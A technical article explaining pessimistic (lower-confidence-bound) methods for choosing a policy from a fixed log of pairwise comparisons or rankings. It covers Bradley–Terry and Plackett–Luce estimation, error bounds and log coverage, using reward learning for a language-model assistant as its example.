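# Pessimism in learning a policy from a fixed log of contextual comparisons

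## Choosing a policy from a fixed log of comparisons

Learning a policy from a fixed log of contextual comparisons is a problem in machine learning and statistics. Each entry in the log records a situation, two or more possible responses, and a judge's choice between them, and no more data will be collected. The learner must use only this log to produce a policy, a rule that picks a response in every situation, including those not in the log. The best-known current example is training language models on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Search engines produce the same kind of data. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) describes engines that show a user a mix of two candidate rankings and observe which ranking the user favours, and notes that such relative feedback is much more reliable than absolute labels.

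Any log contains little data about some actions in some contexts, and a learner that treats all its estimates as equally reliable tends to choose a policy that favors those actions. Pessimism corrects for this by scoring each policy with a low estimate of its value that is still plausible given the log, then choosing the policy with the highest score.

### The log, the policy and the loss

Suppose a company is building an assistant and has paid raters to compare answers. One record might hold the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?", an answer that recommends blotting with cold water, an answer that recommends bleach, and the rater's preference for the first. Each record consists of a context s (the prompt), two responses a₀ and a₁, and a choice y, which is 1 if the rater preferred a₁ and 0 otherwise. The log holds n records. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human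 Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), the prompts come from a fixed distribution ρ, and existing models generate the answers. The logging policy is whatever produced the answers, and the learner cannot control it.

Behind the choices stands a reward r(s,a), an unobserved number for how good answer a is as a reply to prompt s. A policy π assigns an answer π(s) to each prompt. The suboptimality of a learned policy π̂ is the reward it gives up, on average over prompts, against a comparator policy π\*, usually the best one:

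SubOpt(π̂) = E over s∼ρ of [ r(s, π\*(s)) − r(s, π̂(s)) ]

Suppose half the prompts concern stains and half concern tax. If the learned policy gives the best possible answer on stains but falls 0.4 short on tax, its suboptimality is 0.2. This formula does not include the accuracy of the estimated rewards, so a learner can badly misjudge the bleach answer without increasing its suboptimality, provided the error never makes bleach the top answer.

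The task is quite different when the learner can ask for new comparisons. In a contextual dueling bandit, the problem that Dudík and colleagues study, the learner sees a context, chooses two actions, and observes which one wins the "duel". In one version, the learner experiments for a set number of rounds before it commits to a policy. Dudík and colleagues call this almost the same as learning from a passively selected batch, except that the learner chooses who duels. That difference matters a lot, because a learner that overrates the bleach answer will eventually enter it in a duel, see it lose, and lower the estimate. Zhu and colleagues sketch a more deliberate learner, which requests the pair of answers whose difference is least well covered by past comparisons. A learner with a fixed log can do neither, so it gets no new comparisons to correct an overrated answer.

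### From rewards to choices

To get from observed choices back to rewards, a learner needs an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers a₁ to a₀ in context s) = exp(r(s,a₁)) / [exp(r(s,a₀)) + exp(r(s,a₁))] = σ( r(s,a₁) − r(s,a₀) )

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. With a gap of 1, the rater picks the worse answer about 27 times in 100, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The formula also fixes the unit of reward, because each additional unit multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7. A temperature parameter could change that unit, but Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1. The model is restrictive because it gives each answer a single reward, which rules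 out a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

Only the difference of two rewards enters the formula. Add any amount c(s) to the reward of every answer to a prompt and it cancels:

[r(s,a₁) + c(s)] − [r(s,a₀) + c(s)] = r(s,a₁) − r(s,a₀)

Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101. Two reward functions that differ by a shift of this kind give every possible log the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

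The shift doesn't affect which answer is best, because it changes the rewards of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. Suboptimality is a difference within each prompt, so it doesn't change either. The shift does cause a problem for pessimism, because a log that cannot fix any policy's average reward gives no useful lower bound on its plausible values. A learner can only bound how far a policy might fall below, or rise above, another policy, called the baseline policy. Pessimistic methods for comparisons subtract the baseline's value before they measure uncertainty.

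### Why the highest estimate is so often a mistake

The case for pessimism is easiest to see with ordinary scores instead of comparisons. In this example, one prompt has two possible answers, which bandit theory calls arms, and the log records a score between 0 and 1 each time the assistant shows one. The assistant has tried arm 1 ten thousand times, with a mean score of 0.6, and arm 2 once, with a score of 1.

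A learner that maximises the estimated reward picks arm 2. Most people would not, but the learner's mistake takes some care to explain because neither estimate is biased. If the logging were repeated many times, each arm's average score would be correct on average.

The trouble comes from the act of choosing. Write r̂(a) for the mean score of arm a, â for the arm with the highest mean score, and a\* for the arm that is truly best. Since r̂(â) is at least r̂(a\*),

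r(a\*) − r(â) ≤ [ r(a\*) − r̂(a\*) ] + [ r̂(â) − r(â) ]

The error at a\* averages out to zero because which arm is truly best does not depend on the log. The error at â does not, because the learner chose â by looking at the estimates, and an arm can have the highest estimate by being good or by being lucky. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this dependence between the choice and the error a spurious correlation. In their example, every arm has a true reward of zero and the scores carry normally distributed noise of variance 1, so the chosen arm's estimate is the largest of several random draws. With one try per arm, its expected value is about 1.5 for ten arms and about 2.5 for a hundred. If we add one more arm that is truly worth 1 and has been tried thousands of times, the learner will almost certainly pass it over for one of the hundred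 that are worth nothing.

A larger log does not always help. Chen and colleagues give an example with two arms whose true rewards are 1 and 0, with noise of variance 1. The log contains the bad arm exactly once and the good arm every other time. The good arm's average falls below 1 half the time, and the bad arm's single score is above 1 at least 15% of the time, so the greedy learner picks the wrong arm with probability at least 0.075. This holds at every log size from two upwards, because all the additional data comes from the good arm and the estimate for the bad arm never improves. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that the loss can be larger, even with rewards between 0 and 1. For every log size from 500 up, there is a problem in which each record has a better than 90% chance of containing the best arm,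 yet the greedy learner still loses close to 0.3 on average. They explain this informally with many bad arms, each drawn rarely and each occasionally giving a reward of 1, so that one of them is likely to have been drawn once and to have given that reward.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The remedy in both works is to subtract from each arm's mean score a penalty b(a) that shrinks as the number of tries N(a) grows, and then to choose the arm with the largest remainder:

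â = the arm that maximises r̂(a) − b(a)

The remainder is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward exceeds with high probability. For noise of variance 1, Chen and colleagues use b(a) = √(2 log(4A/δ) / N(a)), where A is the number of arms and δ is the accepted probability of error. A smaller penalty is enough for scores between 0 and 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues use b(a) = √(log(2A/δ) / (2N(a))), which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on the probability that an average of bounded draws is far from its mean. With δ = 0.05, the values for the two arms are as follows.

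| | Tries | Mean score | Penalty | Mean minus penalty | Mean plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.585 | 0.615 |
| Arm 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.48 | −0.48 | 2.48 |

Arm 1 is the clear choice. The lower bound for arm 2 is below zero, and scores cannot be negative, so at this level of confidence the log does not constrain arm 2's score from below. Chen and colleagues' larger penalty changes the lower bounds to 0.57 for arm 1 and −2.19 for arm 2, but arm 1 is still chosen.

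Arm 2 may well be the better arm, and its one perfect score is some evidence that it is, but the rule chooses the arm whose reward is better supported by the log. If the log held thirteen tries of arm 2, all scoring 1, its lower bound would rise to 0.59 and the rule would choose it instead. The last column of the table applies to a learner that can still experiment. Online methods typically add the penalty as a bonus and try the arm with the highest total, here arm 2, because if the arm does poorly, the next estimate will reflect that. An offline learner can't collect more data to correct its estimate, so it subtracts the penalty instead.

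What the learner gets in return is a guarantee that depends on very little. Suppose that every arm's true reward lies within b(a) of its mean score, which happens with high probability. Then

r(a\*) ≤ r̂(a\*) + b(a\*) = [ r̂(a\*) − b(a\*) ] + 2b(a\*) ≤ [ r̂(â) − b(â) ] + 2b(a\*) ≤ r(â) + 2b(a\*)

The middle inequality holds because â has the largest lower bound. So the loss is at most 2b(a\*), twice the penalty of the best arm. The bound doesn't depend on how often the log contains the bad arms, which removes the weakness of the greedy learner. If arm 1 is best, the learner loses at most 0.03. If arm 2 is best, the bound is 2.96, which is too large to be informative. The learner may then lose as much as 0.4, and no method can do much about that with one observation.

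For a log of N tries, Chen and colleagues state the bound as 4√(C\* log(4A/δ) / N), provided N is at least 8C\* log(2/δ). Here C\* is 1 divided by the probability that the logging policy picks the best arm. The proof also works with any other arm in place of the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues conclude that the learner competes with every option the log covers well, even when the best option is not among them.

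The same work identifies a weakness in the lower-confidence-bound rule when the logging policy picks the best arm more than half the time. Ignoring the scores and choosing the most frequent arm then gives an error that falls exponentially in N, far faster than the 1/√N guaranteed for the lower-confidence-bound rule. Raising the penalty without limit turns the lower-confidence-bound rule into the most-frequent-arm rule, while lowering it to zero gives the greedy learner. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting is optimal for logs from both expert and non-expert policies. With two or more contexts, however, the lower-confidence-bound rule matches the best achievable rate for both kinds of log, up to logarithmic factors.

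With several contexts, the learner keeps a separate count N(s,a) for each context and response, and applies the rule within each context. The theorem's penalty is too large to use directly, because it contains a factor of 2,000 under the square root. With a hundred prompts, two answers each and δ = 0.05, the penalty falls below 1 (the entire range of the scores) only after about 18,000 tries of each answer to each prompt. Counting also fails for free-form prompts, since hardly any prompt occurs twice. The learner therefore has to share information between prompts. The standard way is to describe each prompt-answer pair by d features φ(s,a) and assume a linear reward, r(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩, with one unknown weight per feature.

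### From scored logs to comparisons

Discounting uncertain estimates dates back to at least 2015, when Swaminathan and Joachims, working with logs of scored choices, penalised policies whose estimated performance had high variance. The idea spread quickly around 2019 and 2020 in offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning sequences of decisions from old data. Jin and colleagues sort the methods of those years into two overlapping families, those that keep the learned policy away from actions the data cover poorly and those that lower the estimated value of such actions. These methods worked in experiments, but most of the theory still assumed that the data covered every state and action, or every policy the learner might consider, which logs rarely do.

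Jin and colleagues removed that assumption at the end of 2020. They showed that if the penalty bounds the estimation error everywhere with high probability, the suboptimality stays below twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. This extends the 2b(a\*) bound to many steps. In March 2021, Rashidinejad and colleagues published the analysis in terms of C\*, which requires the log to cover only one good policy.

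Both of those works assume that the log contains scores. Zhu and Jiao, who had co-written the 2021 analysis, extended the argument to comparisons with Jordan in January 2023. They replaced the count N(a) with a matrix built from the feature differences of the compared pairs, because a comparison gives information about the gap between two answers, and the log may contain an answer thousands of times without ever linking it to the rival that matters. They also give a problem with four answers in which the greedy choice, made from rewards fitted by maximum likelihood, loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the loss of the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They connect the greedy failure to overoptimization, the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues had observed in 2022 in policies trained against a learned reward model.

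For the company with its rated answers, the procedure runs in this order:

1. Estimate the rewards. Find the weights θ under which the Bradley–Terry model makes the raters' recorded choices most probable.
2. Check what the log covers. Compute the difference covariance Σ, the average outer product of the feature differences φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₀), which shows which gaps between answers the comparisons pin down and which they leave loose.
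3. Form the confidence set, which contains every θ that the log does not rule out at error probability δ. It is narrow in the directions that Σ covers well and wide in the others.
4. For each candidate policy, find the smallest value that any θ in the confidence set gives it, counted relative to the baseline policy. This is the policy's lower confidence bound.
5. Choose the policy whose lower confidence bound is largest.

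## Estimating rewards from pairs and rankings

Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, estimating rewards from the company's log means estimating the d weights in θ. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues take φ from a pretrained model with its last layer removed. They keep φ fixed, so learning the reward means fitting one new last layer.

### The likelihood of a log of pairs

Raters' choices depend only on reward differences, so each record matters only through the difference between its two feature vectors:

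xᵢ = φ(sᵢ, a₁) − φ(sᵢ, a₀)

The rater in record i prefers a₁ with probability σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) and a₀ with probability σ(−⟨θ, xᵢ⟩). The likelihood of the log is the product, over all records, of the probability of the choice the rater made. Taking its logarithm, changing the sign and dividing by n gives a loss:

ℓ(θ) = − average over i of [ yᵢ log σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) ]

The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the θ with the smallest loss. Suppose the only feature is 1 for the answer that recommends blotting and 0 for the answer that recommends bleach. If 73 of 100 raters prefer blotting, the loss is smallest where σ(θ) = 0.73, so θ̂ = log(73/27), or about 0.99.

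The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that maximising the average probability of the recorded choices is a different problem from maximising their average log-probability. In the example, if the model gives blotting a probability p of winning, the average probability of the recorded choices is 0.73p + 0.27(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1, which would mean that raters never prefer bleach. With the logarithm, the log-probability of the 27 choices of bleach falls without bound as p approaches 1, and the average is highest at p = 0.73.

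If all 100 raters had preferred blotting, the loss would keep falling as θ grew, so no finite θ would minimize it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by searching only among weight vectors of length at most B, and they assume that no feature vector is longer than L. They also require the weights to sum to zero. When each answer has its own weight, this rules out adding the same constant to every reward, which would leave the comparison probabilities unchanged.

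No formula gives the minimum of the loss, but the loss is convex, so a learner can find the minimum by ordinary gradient descent. Each step requires a pass over the entire log. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, put the total computing time at order n log n for an estimate accurate enough that the remaining optimisation error does not matter.

### How far the estimate can be from the truth

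Write θ\* for the true weights and Δ = θ̂ − θ\* for the error. The bound on Δ uses the difference covariance

Σ = average over i of xᵢ xᵢᵀ

which defines a way of measuring the length of any vector:

‖Δ‖²\_Σ = Δᵀ Σ Δ = average over i of ⟨Δ, xᵢ⟩²

The error in the estimated reward gap between the two answers in record i is ⟨Δ, xᵢ⟩, so ‖Δ‖\_Σ is the root-mean-square of these errors over the pairs that raters compared. Adding λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, to Σ adds λ‖Δ‖² to the squared norm and keeps the matrix invertible when the log has no information about some directions.

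Zhu and colleagues prove, as their Lemma 3.1, that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖\_{Σ+λI} ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

where C is a constant that is the same for every problem, and

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB))

The lemma as printed has exp(LB) and exp(−LB) in γ, but its proof gives the constant used here. A single reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) restates the lemma for features of length at most 1 and also uses the larger exponent. If LB is 3, the printed formula makes γ about 18 times too large, which understates the data requirement by a factor of more than 300.

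The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. It grows with the square root of the number of features but depends little on the required confidence. With 1,000 features, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises d + log(1/δ) only from 1,003 to 1,009. Adding λI introduces the term λB². Zhu and colleagues show that λ can be zero if Σ is invertible, and that otherwise setting λ to (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) makes the two terms equal, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

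The probability in the lemma is over the raters' choices, with the logged pairs held fixed. The lemma therefore applies to any log, even one whose logging policy produced a very odd selection of answers, as long as the raters' choices are independent of one another.

### Why the bound holds

The proof has three steps and adapts an argument that Shah and colleagues published in 2015 for the case where each answer has its own weight.

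**Curvature of the loss.** The matrix of second derivatives of ℓ is the average over i of σ′(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ xᵢᵀ, where σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is the slope of the logistic curve. The slope is 1/4 at a reward difference of zero and falls as the difference grows in either direction. Over differences between −2LB and 2LB, its smallest value is γ. The curvature is therefore at least γΣ in every direction, and the loss rises above its tangent at θ\* by at least a quadratic amount:

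ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ\*) − ⟨∇ℓ(θ\*), Δ⟩ ≥ (γ/2) ‖Δ‖²\_Σ

Zhu and colleagues leave out the half, which affects only the constant C.

**Size of the gradient at the truth.** With unlimited data, the loss would be flat at θ\*. With n records, its gradient there is

∇ℓ(θ\*) = − average over i of [ yᵢ − σ(⟨θ\*, xᵢ⟩) ] xᵢ

The bracket is the rater's choice minus the probability of that choice under the true weights. It averages zero and never exceeds 1 in size, so across many independent records the terms largely cancel. The proof measures the gradient in the norm of the inverse matrix (Σ + λI)⁻¹, which adjusts for how much the compared answers differ in each direction. In that norm, the expected squared length is at most d/(4n). The 4 is there because the variance of a yes-or-no choice is at most 1/4. The d is there because n noisy choices can push the estimate in only d independent directions. An inequality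 for sums of bounded noise then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the length is at most

G = √( C₁ (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where C₁ is another constant.

**Combination.** The estimate minimises the loss, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ\*). Substituting this into the curvature inequality gives

(γ/2) ‖Δ‖²\_Σ ≤ −⟨∇ℓ(θ\*), Δ⟩ ≤ G · ‖Δ‖\_{Σ+λI}

Both θ̂ and θ\* have length at most B, so the plain squared length of Δ is at most 4B². Adding (γ/2)λ times that squared length to both sides, and writing u for ‖Δ‖\_{Σ+λI}, gives

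(γ/2) u² ≤ G u + 2γλB²

Solving for u gives u ≤ 2G/γ + 2B√λ, which is the lemma up to the constant. The gradient term is divided by γ because the same small gradient at the truth allows the minimum to be farther away when the loss is shaped like a shallow bowl than when it is shaped like a steep one.

Zhu and colleagues note that the argument still works if the optimiser stops a little early, since a final loss within ε of the minimum only adds a term in ε to the bound.

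### Why lopsided comparisons carry little information

The constant γ affects the bound more than anything else in it. The table shows γ under three assumptions about the largest possible reward difference, 2LB, and how much data the bound then requires for the same error.

| Largest reward difference | Probability that the better answer wins | γ | Data required, relative to a difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
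| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 35 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | about 1,800 |

With 1,000 features, δ = 0.05, λ = 0 and C = 1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 after about 9 million comparisons if differences reach 2, and about 16 billion if they reach 6. The estimate may well be that accurate with far fewer comparisons.

Two reward models can disagree a lot about the size of a reward gap while both predict a nearly certain win, and the rater's choice then gives almost no evidence for one over the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. For example, the formula predicts that the option with the lower reward will win 2.5 of 1,000 comparisons if the rewards differ by 6, and 0.9 if they differ by 7. It takes thousands of comparisons to tell these gaps apart, but only a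 few dozen to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, because the predicted wins are then 500 and 731 in 1,000.

The lemma exaggerates the effect, though. The curvature step of the proof treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as possible, even if most pairs in the log are close. The gradient step uses a noise level that only close comparisons have. The variance of a choice with probability p is p(1 − p), which is also the slope of the logistic curve at that point. So a lopsided comparison adds little curvature and little noise, but the proof accounts only for the low curvature.

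Later analyses use both halves. They replace Σ with a matrix H that weights each comparison by its slope:

H = average over i of σ′(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ xᵢᵀ

Li and colleagues give a bound for fixed logs that has no exponential factor when they measure the error with a matrix of this kind. H is never smaller than γΣ, so converting their bound back to Σ multiplies it by at most 1/√γ, compared with 1/γ in the lemma. In the worst case, going from differences of 2 to differences of 6 then multiplies the data requirement by about 43 instead of 1,800. If most of the logged comparisons are close, H is much larger than γΣ and the multiplier is smaller still. Their estimator goes through the log once and updates θ after each record, rather than computing the maximum likelihood estimate. This reduces the computing time from n log n to n. Latham and Moharrami report a tighter version of the lemma's bound for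 the maximum likelihood estimate, which similarly uses the actual information in each comparison.

Zhang and colleagues study a learner that chooses its own comparisons. For general reward functions, they remove the exponential factor from the main term of their bound on the reward lost over time, leaving it only in a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In each round, their learner takes the answer it currently rates highest and pairs it with another for which the plausible reward functions give different reward gaps. A learner with a fixed log cannot choose its comparisons this way. If the logging policy paired good answers with terrible ones, the learner has only those lopsided comparisons to learn from.

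B must be large enough to include the true weights, or the lemma does not apply. But a larger B also allows larger differences, and once differences are large, each additional unit in the largest allowed difference multiplies the lemma's data requirement by about e², or 7.4.

### What the bound leaves open

A small ‖Δ‖\_Σ means that the estimated gaps are accurate, on average, for the pairs in the log, but individual weights may still be inaccurate. Suppose the company describes each answer by three features: how safe its advice is for the fabric, how long it is, and whether it mentions a professional cleaner. Of 1,000 logged pairs, 990 differ only in safety and 10 differ only in length, each by one unit. Then Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.99, 0.01 and 0.

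If the lemma guarantees ‖Δ‖\_Σ ≤ 0.1, the error in the safety weight is at most 0.1/√0.99, or about 0.1. The error in the length weight can be as large as 0.1/√0.01 = 1. Only B limits the error in the cleaner weight, because the norm multiplies this error by zero. More records of the same kind would shrink the 0.1 but provide no information about cleaners. Latham and Moharrami point out that moving θ along such a direction changes no comparison probability, so many values of θ can maximize the likelihood. The reward of an answer that recommends a cleaner can therefore have a large error even when the bound holds, and a policy that chooses such answers inherits that error. Pessimistic methods handle this by using the right-hand side of the lemma as the radius of the confidence set.

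The lemma also assumes that the true reward is linear in φ. Latham and Moharrami warn that fitting a linear last layer on a frozen network doesn't make this true, and that the bound doesn't automatically apply to a reward model whose features are trained along with the last layer.

### Rankings of several answers

Raters often see more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked K answers to each prompt from best to worst. The usual model for such data is the Plackett–Luce model, which describes a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of the K answers, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(r):

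P(ranking) = product over k = 1, …, K of exp(reward of the answer ranked k) / [ sum of exp(reward) over the answers ranked k or lower ]

Suppose three answers to the red-wine question have rewards of 2 (blot with cold water), 1 (sprinkle baking soda) and 0 (use bleach). The probability that a rater ranks them in that order is

e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) × 1 = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

The other five orders have a total probability of 0.514. Blotting comes before baking soda in three of the six orders, and the probabilities of those three add up to 0.731, which is σ(1). This happens because, under the Plackett–Luce model, the order of any two answers in a longer ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model, whatever the other answers are.

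That property gives the learner two ways to estimate θ. The full-likelihood estimator maximises the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole rankings. The split estimator, which InstructGPT's developers used, breaks each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model as if each pair were a separate comparison.

Splitting a ranking into pairs ignores the dependence between those pairs. For the three answers above, the product of the pairwise probabilities is 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471, while the ranking's probability is 0.486. Such products sum to only 0.873 over all six possible orders. The remaining 0.127 is the probability that three independent comparisons would form a cycle, such as blotting beating soda, soda beating bleach and bleach beating blotting, which a ranking can't contain. Once a ranking has blotting above soda and soda above bleach, blotting must be above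 bleach, but the split estimator counts that third pair as further evidence.

### Bounds for the two estimators

In Theorems 4.1 and 4.2, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound for each estimator. In both bounds, n is the number of rankings and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over all pairs in all rankings.

| | Full likelihood (Theorem 4.1) | Split into pairs (Theorem 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖\_{Σ+λI} | C√( K⁴(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ) | C√( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ) |
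| γ | exp(−4LB) | 1/(2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB)) |

In theory, the split estimator looks far better. The factor K⁴ alone multiplies the data requirement of the full-likelihood estimator by 256 for rankings of four and by 6,561 for rankings of nine. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis of the full likelihood is loose, but point out that this makes little difference to their results because they consider only short rankings. People are bad at comparing many things at once, and one recommendation cited by Zhu and colleagues puts the limit at seven.

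The analysis does appear to be loose. When K = 2, the two estimators are identical because a ranking of two answers is a comparison, yet the theorems give different values of γ. At LB = 1, γ is 0.018 in the full-likelihood theorem and 0.105 in the split theorem. The gap widens exponentially as LB grows, so no choice of C can make up for it.

A second reason comes from *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), which shows that one ranking of K = 2m answers can replace m independent comparisons under the Plackett–Luce model. Rankings from this model are distributed as if a rater added an independent Gumbel error to each answer's reward and then sorted the answers. Pairs with no answer in common share no errors, so their outcomes are independent. A learner could therefore take four such pairs at random from each ranking of nine, discard the rest, and apply the pairwise lemma to 4n comparisons.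 The resulting bound improves with K, so it would be strange if using the whole ranking were thousands of times worse than using a small part of it.

The K⁴ comes from two worst-case steps in the bound on the gradient. One factor of K² covers the noise in a ranking, which the proof allows to be as large as K in total. The other covers the number of pairs, since each ranking contributes K(K−1)/2 feature differences. The proof multiplies the two as if the noise could point in the worst direction for all pairs at once. The printed version also mistakenly bounds the total squared noise of all n rankings by a quantity that does not grow with n. Counting independent directions, as in the pairwise proof, fixes this and gives the same K⁴.

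### How much a ranking is worth

For large n, both estimators are approximately normally distributed around the true weights (Theorem 4.3 of Zhu and colleagues). The covariance of the full-likelihood estimator is 1/n times the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the likelihood of one ranking changes with θ. By a standard result, no estimator of the split type can have a smaller covariance than this in large samples. The split estimator's covariance has a "sandwich" form, with the variance of the gradient between two copies of the inverse curvature. For a full likelihood, the gradient variance equals the curvature, so the product reduces to a single inverse. For the split loss, the two differ because the pairs in a ranking are correlated.

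The size of the difference is easiest to see when all K answers have equal rewards. Suppose m answers are left to rank. The choice of the best of them has information equal to 1/m² times the sum of xxᵀ over the pairs among them, and a given pair is still in the running with probability m(m−1)/(K(K−1)). Adding this up from m = 2 to m = K gives an information matrix of

½ [ K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) ] Σ

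for one ranking, compared with ¼Σ for one comparison. A similar calculation for the split estimator gives 3K(K−1)/(8(K+1)) times Σ. Dividing both by the ¼ shows how many separate comparisons a ranking is worth.

| Answers ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in comparisons, full likelihood | Worth in comparisons, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
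| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

A ranking of nine is thus worth far more than one comparison, but only about a third of the 36 it contains. Neither theorem reflects this gain over a single comparison, since even the split bound is no better for n rankings of nine than for n pairs. The table also shows that the split estimator needs only about 6% more rankings to match the full likelihood at K = 4, and 14% more at K = 9. These numbers would be different with unequal rewards.

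A simulation by Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this. They drew the features and the true weights at random from a three-dimensional normal distribution, and compared the two estimators on 10 to 500 rankings of four and of nine answers. Both errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full-likelihood estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine. The two bounds, taken at face value, would suggest the opposite. However, the setup favors the full likelihood, because there are three features and the rankings follow the assumed model.

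According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from rankings, Lee, Yi and Oh proved that under the Plackett–Luce model the amount of data needed can fall as rankings get longer, which earlier analyses had failed to show. Their result requires the selected observations to be informative enough, which may not be true of a fixed log. In their experiments, splitting rankings into pairs was faster to compute and worked better than using the full likelihood on the same rankings. So the theoretical advantage of the full likelihood, which is modest at practical values of K, does not always lead to better results.

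The same paper reports a result by Xu and Kankanhalli on near-certain preferences. Under both the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models, a tiny change in one probability that is close to 0 or 1 can greatly change the predictions for other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the Plackett–Luce model is less sensitive to such changes.

Longer rankings can also make Σ larger in directions that single pairs would miss, because nine answers to one prompt differ in more ways than two do. But if none of the nine mentions a professional cleaner, all 36 pairwise differences are zero in that feature, and neither estimator can learn its weight.

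## Checking what the log covers

Of the company's 1,000 logged pairs, 990 measure the effect of safety, 10 the effect of length, and none the effect of mentioning a cleaner. These gaps matter more for some policies than for others, so the company needs to know how well the log supports each candidate before choosing one.

### Why counting appearances is misleading

Counting how often each answer appears is usually enough to check coverage in a log of scores, but not in a log of comparisons. An answer can appear in every comparison without our knowing how it ranks against some alternatives. Suppose all 1,000 records compare blotting with bleach as ways to remove a stain. We can estimate the difference in quality between those two answers precisely, but we can't tell how blotting compares with baking soda, and a million more records of the same kind would not help.

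A log can also cover an answer that no rater saw. Suppose 500 records compare a long safe answer with a long unsafe one, and another 500 compare a long unsafe answer with a short unsafe one. None includes a short safe answer. Under a linear reward, that answer's advantage over the long unsafe one is the effect of safety plus the effect of brevity, and the log measures each effect 500 times. This inference depends on the linear assumption, so it could be wrong. If short safe answers left out a step that makes the method work, raters would dislike them, and no calculation on this log would reveal it.

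### The linear coverage coefficient

Let v be the average feature vector of the baseline policy, and let x̄ be the average feature difference between a candidate policy π and the baseline:

x̄ = E over s∼ρ of [ φ(s, π(s)) ] − v

The true advantage of π over the baseline is ⟨θ\*, x̄⟩ and the estimated advantage is ⟨θ̂, x̄⟩, so the error is ⟨Δ, x̄⟩. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits this error into two factors:

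|⟨Δ, x̄⟩| ≤ ‖Δ‖\_{Σ+λI} × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) x̄‖

The lemma on the maximum likelihood estimate bounds the first factor, which is the same for every policy. The second factor, the linear coverage coefficient, depends on the policy, the baseline and the compared answers, but not on the raters' choices. When Σ is invertible and λ is zero, it equals the largest possible ratio of the error in the policy's advantage to the root-mean-square error on the logged pairs. With a coefficient of 10, an error of 0.1 on the logged pairs can become an error of 1 in the policy's advantage. Since the first factor shrinks like 1/√n, a policy with a coefficient of 10 requires a hundred times as many comparisons as one with a coefficient of 1 to get the same bound.

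### Choosing the baseline

Zhu and colleagues show why the baseline matters with one context and two responses, whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). The responses differ only in the second feature, so Σ has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. For a policy that picks the first response, the squared coefficient is

- 1/λ + 1/(1 + λ) if v = (0,0)
- 1/(1 + λ) if v = (1,0), the features of the second response

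With v = (0,0), the coefficient is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and about 100 at λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero. With v = (1,0) and the same log, it never exceeds 1. The first feature is 1 for both responses, so the comparisons give no information about its weight, yet with a baseline of zero the policy's value depends on that weight. Subtracting the second response's features removes that dependence.

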